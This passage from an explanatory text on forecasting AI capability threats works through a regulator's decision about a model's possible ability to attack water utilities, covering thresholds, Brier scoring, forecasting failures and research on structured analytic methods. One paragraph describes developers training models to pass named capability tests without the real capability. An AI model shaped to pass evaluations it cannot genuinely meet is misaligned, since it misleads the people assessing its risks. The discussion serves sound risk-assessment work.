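| Restore manual controls at pumping stations | $30 million | $120 million | 20% |
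| Disconnect all pumps from outside networks | $280 million | $120 million | 70% |

At 64%, the regulator should restore the manual controls. Even the lowest figure in the table of ratios, 31%, is above the 20% threshold, so better estimates of the ratios would probably not change that advice. If a false alarm also cost $20 million in lost trust, the threshold would rise only to 29%.

The regulator should not yet disconnect the pumps. If the analyst had counted the news stories separately and reported 88%, the regulator would have disconnected them. At a true probability of 64%, disconnecting has an expected cost of $101 million (36% of $280 million), while waiting has an expected cost of $77 million (64% of $120 million). The double counting would therefore have cost $24 million on average. Because the range of 45–75% includes the 70% threshold, a second independent test could change this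 decision and may be worth paying for.

The analyst estimates the probability of a disaster, and the official should decide how bad a missed warning or a false alarm would be. If the analyst quietly raises her estimate because a disaster would be terrible, the harm of a missed warning is counted twice, since the official's threshold for issuing a warning already accounts for it.

### Recording and scoring the judgement

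The analyst saves the forecast with its date, indicators, grades and ratios, and notes who received it and what they decided. When the outcome is known, she calculates a Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the development happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 64% scores 0.13 if the development happens and 0.41 if not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

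One score is little evidence of an analyst's skill, because even when 64% is a good forecast, the development will fail to happen 36% of the time. Even after 20 forecasts of 64%, between 9 and 17 of the developments could happen without giving much reason to doubt her. She will get useful feedback sooner if she also scores smaller forecasts, such as whether each indicator will appear by its deadline.

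The note about who received the warning matters if things go badly. Langan Riekhof and Lin want reviewers of technological surprises to ask why nobody heeded the warnings or prepared. They argue that officials can escape responsibility for their inaction when reviewers look only for failures of warning.

### How the process fails

A common mistake is to discount all evidence equally because of hype. An analyst who dismissed everything connected with Corvane, including the institute's test, would have stayed at 10%. The habit would eventually show in her records, because developments she had rated at 10% would happen much more often than one time in ten. Her notes would also show that she had assigned the same ratio to a vague boast and to a result that outsiders had reproduced.

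Another failure is to read every silence as concealment. If an announcement makes a capability more likely, silence must make it less likely. In the water case there was a 33% chance of an announcement, which would raise the probability to 18%, and a 67% chance of silence, which would lower it to 6%. The weighted average is 10%, the analyst's starting estimate. If her table gives a ratio above 1 for both an announcement and silence, she has made a mistake, since she would become more worried whatever happened. Silence can still suggest concealment if a developer with a strong model would be more likely to keep quiet than one without, but then she must treat an announcement as reassuring.

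Developers can also train their models to do well on the indicators. Suppose the institute's test becomes well known and companies train their models on similar networks. The chance that a model passes without being able to attack a real water company might rise from 5% to 20%. The ratio would then fall from 8 to 2, and the same evidence would give a probability of 31% instead of 64%. The usual sign of this is rapid improvement on the named test without similar improvement on related ones. The analyst can guard against it by keeping some indicators private and replacing those that developers have started to target.

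Failing to score forecasts hides all the other failures. It is easy to spot in a file of old warnings, because the warnings give no dates and say that things "could" or "may" happen. The analysts who wrote them can't say how often they were right, and usually remember their successes.

### Do structured methods improve accuracy?

Intelligence services teach several structured methods for weighing evidence. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised to stop people from noticing only the evidence for their favourite explanation. The analyst puts the hypotheses in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, and rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. She then adds up only the inconsistencies, and the hypothesis with the fewest is supposed to be the most likely.

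Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH on 227 Canadian graduates, who had to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case contained a background check and statements from two informants with Admiralty grades. The probabilities given by people who used ACH were no more consistent than those given by people who used no method, and both groups changed their minds less than they should have, given their own estimates of the evidence. The participants were not intelligence analysts and had only a short introduction to ACH. The experiment also did not measure whether their probabilities were accurate.

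Professional analysts have not done much better with ACH. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which intelligence analysts who used it gave less consistent and marginally less accurate probabilities than colleagues who did not, and were less likely to use starting rates. With only 50 analysts, the small difference in accuracy may have been due to chance. ACH helped them recognise which evidence was most useful, but this did not improve their final answers.

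ACH may be particularly unsuitable for repetitive evidence. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel cite, users tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the duplication more obvious. An analyst who gave each of the three stories about Corvane its own row could easily make the same mistake.

Forecasting tournaments are better supported by evidence. Participants give numerical probabilities for many questions with set deadlines, and the organisers score the answers. In tournaments that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015, volunteers who received about an hour of training in probability were roughly 10% more accurate than those without it. Short training has also helped intelligence analysts. In a study that Karvetski and Mandel cite, only 53% of analysts consistently chose the explanation they had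 just rated more probable. After brief instruction in updating with Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the multiplication of odds, 83% did.

The evidence that tournaments beat ordinary intelligence work is weaker. A 2018 study found that a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, where staff traded on the outcomes of events, was more accurate than traditional reports. Mandel (2019) urged scepticism. The reports had not stated numerical probabilities, so five analysts had to estimate what each one implied, and those analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. Tournament questions also tend to have clear answers within months, while outsiders may wait years to learn what a developer's internal model could do.

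Averaging takes little effort and has reasonable support. When researchers adjusted the 50 analysts' probabilities so that they added up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 brought the total reduction to 61%, and averaging just two or three analysts' answers gave most of the gain from this step. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, so much of the benefit came from cancelling out extreme guesses. But averaging improved the ranking of the hypotheses only when the answers came from real analysts.

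The water analyst could therefore ask two colleagues to fill in their own tables of indicators before they see hers. If their estimates were 50% and 75%, the average of all three would be 63%. The regulator would still restore the manual controls and leave the pumps connected, although the colleague who estimated 75% would have disconnected them.
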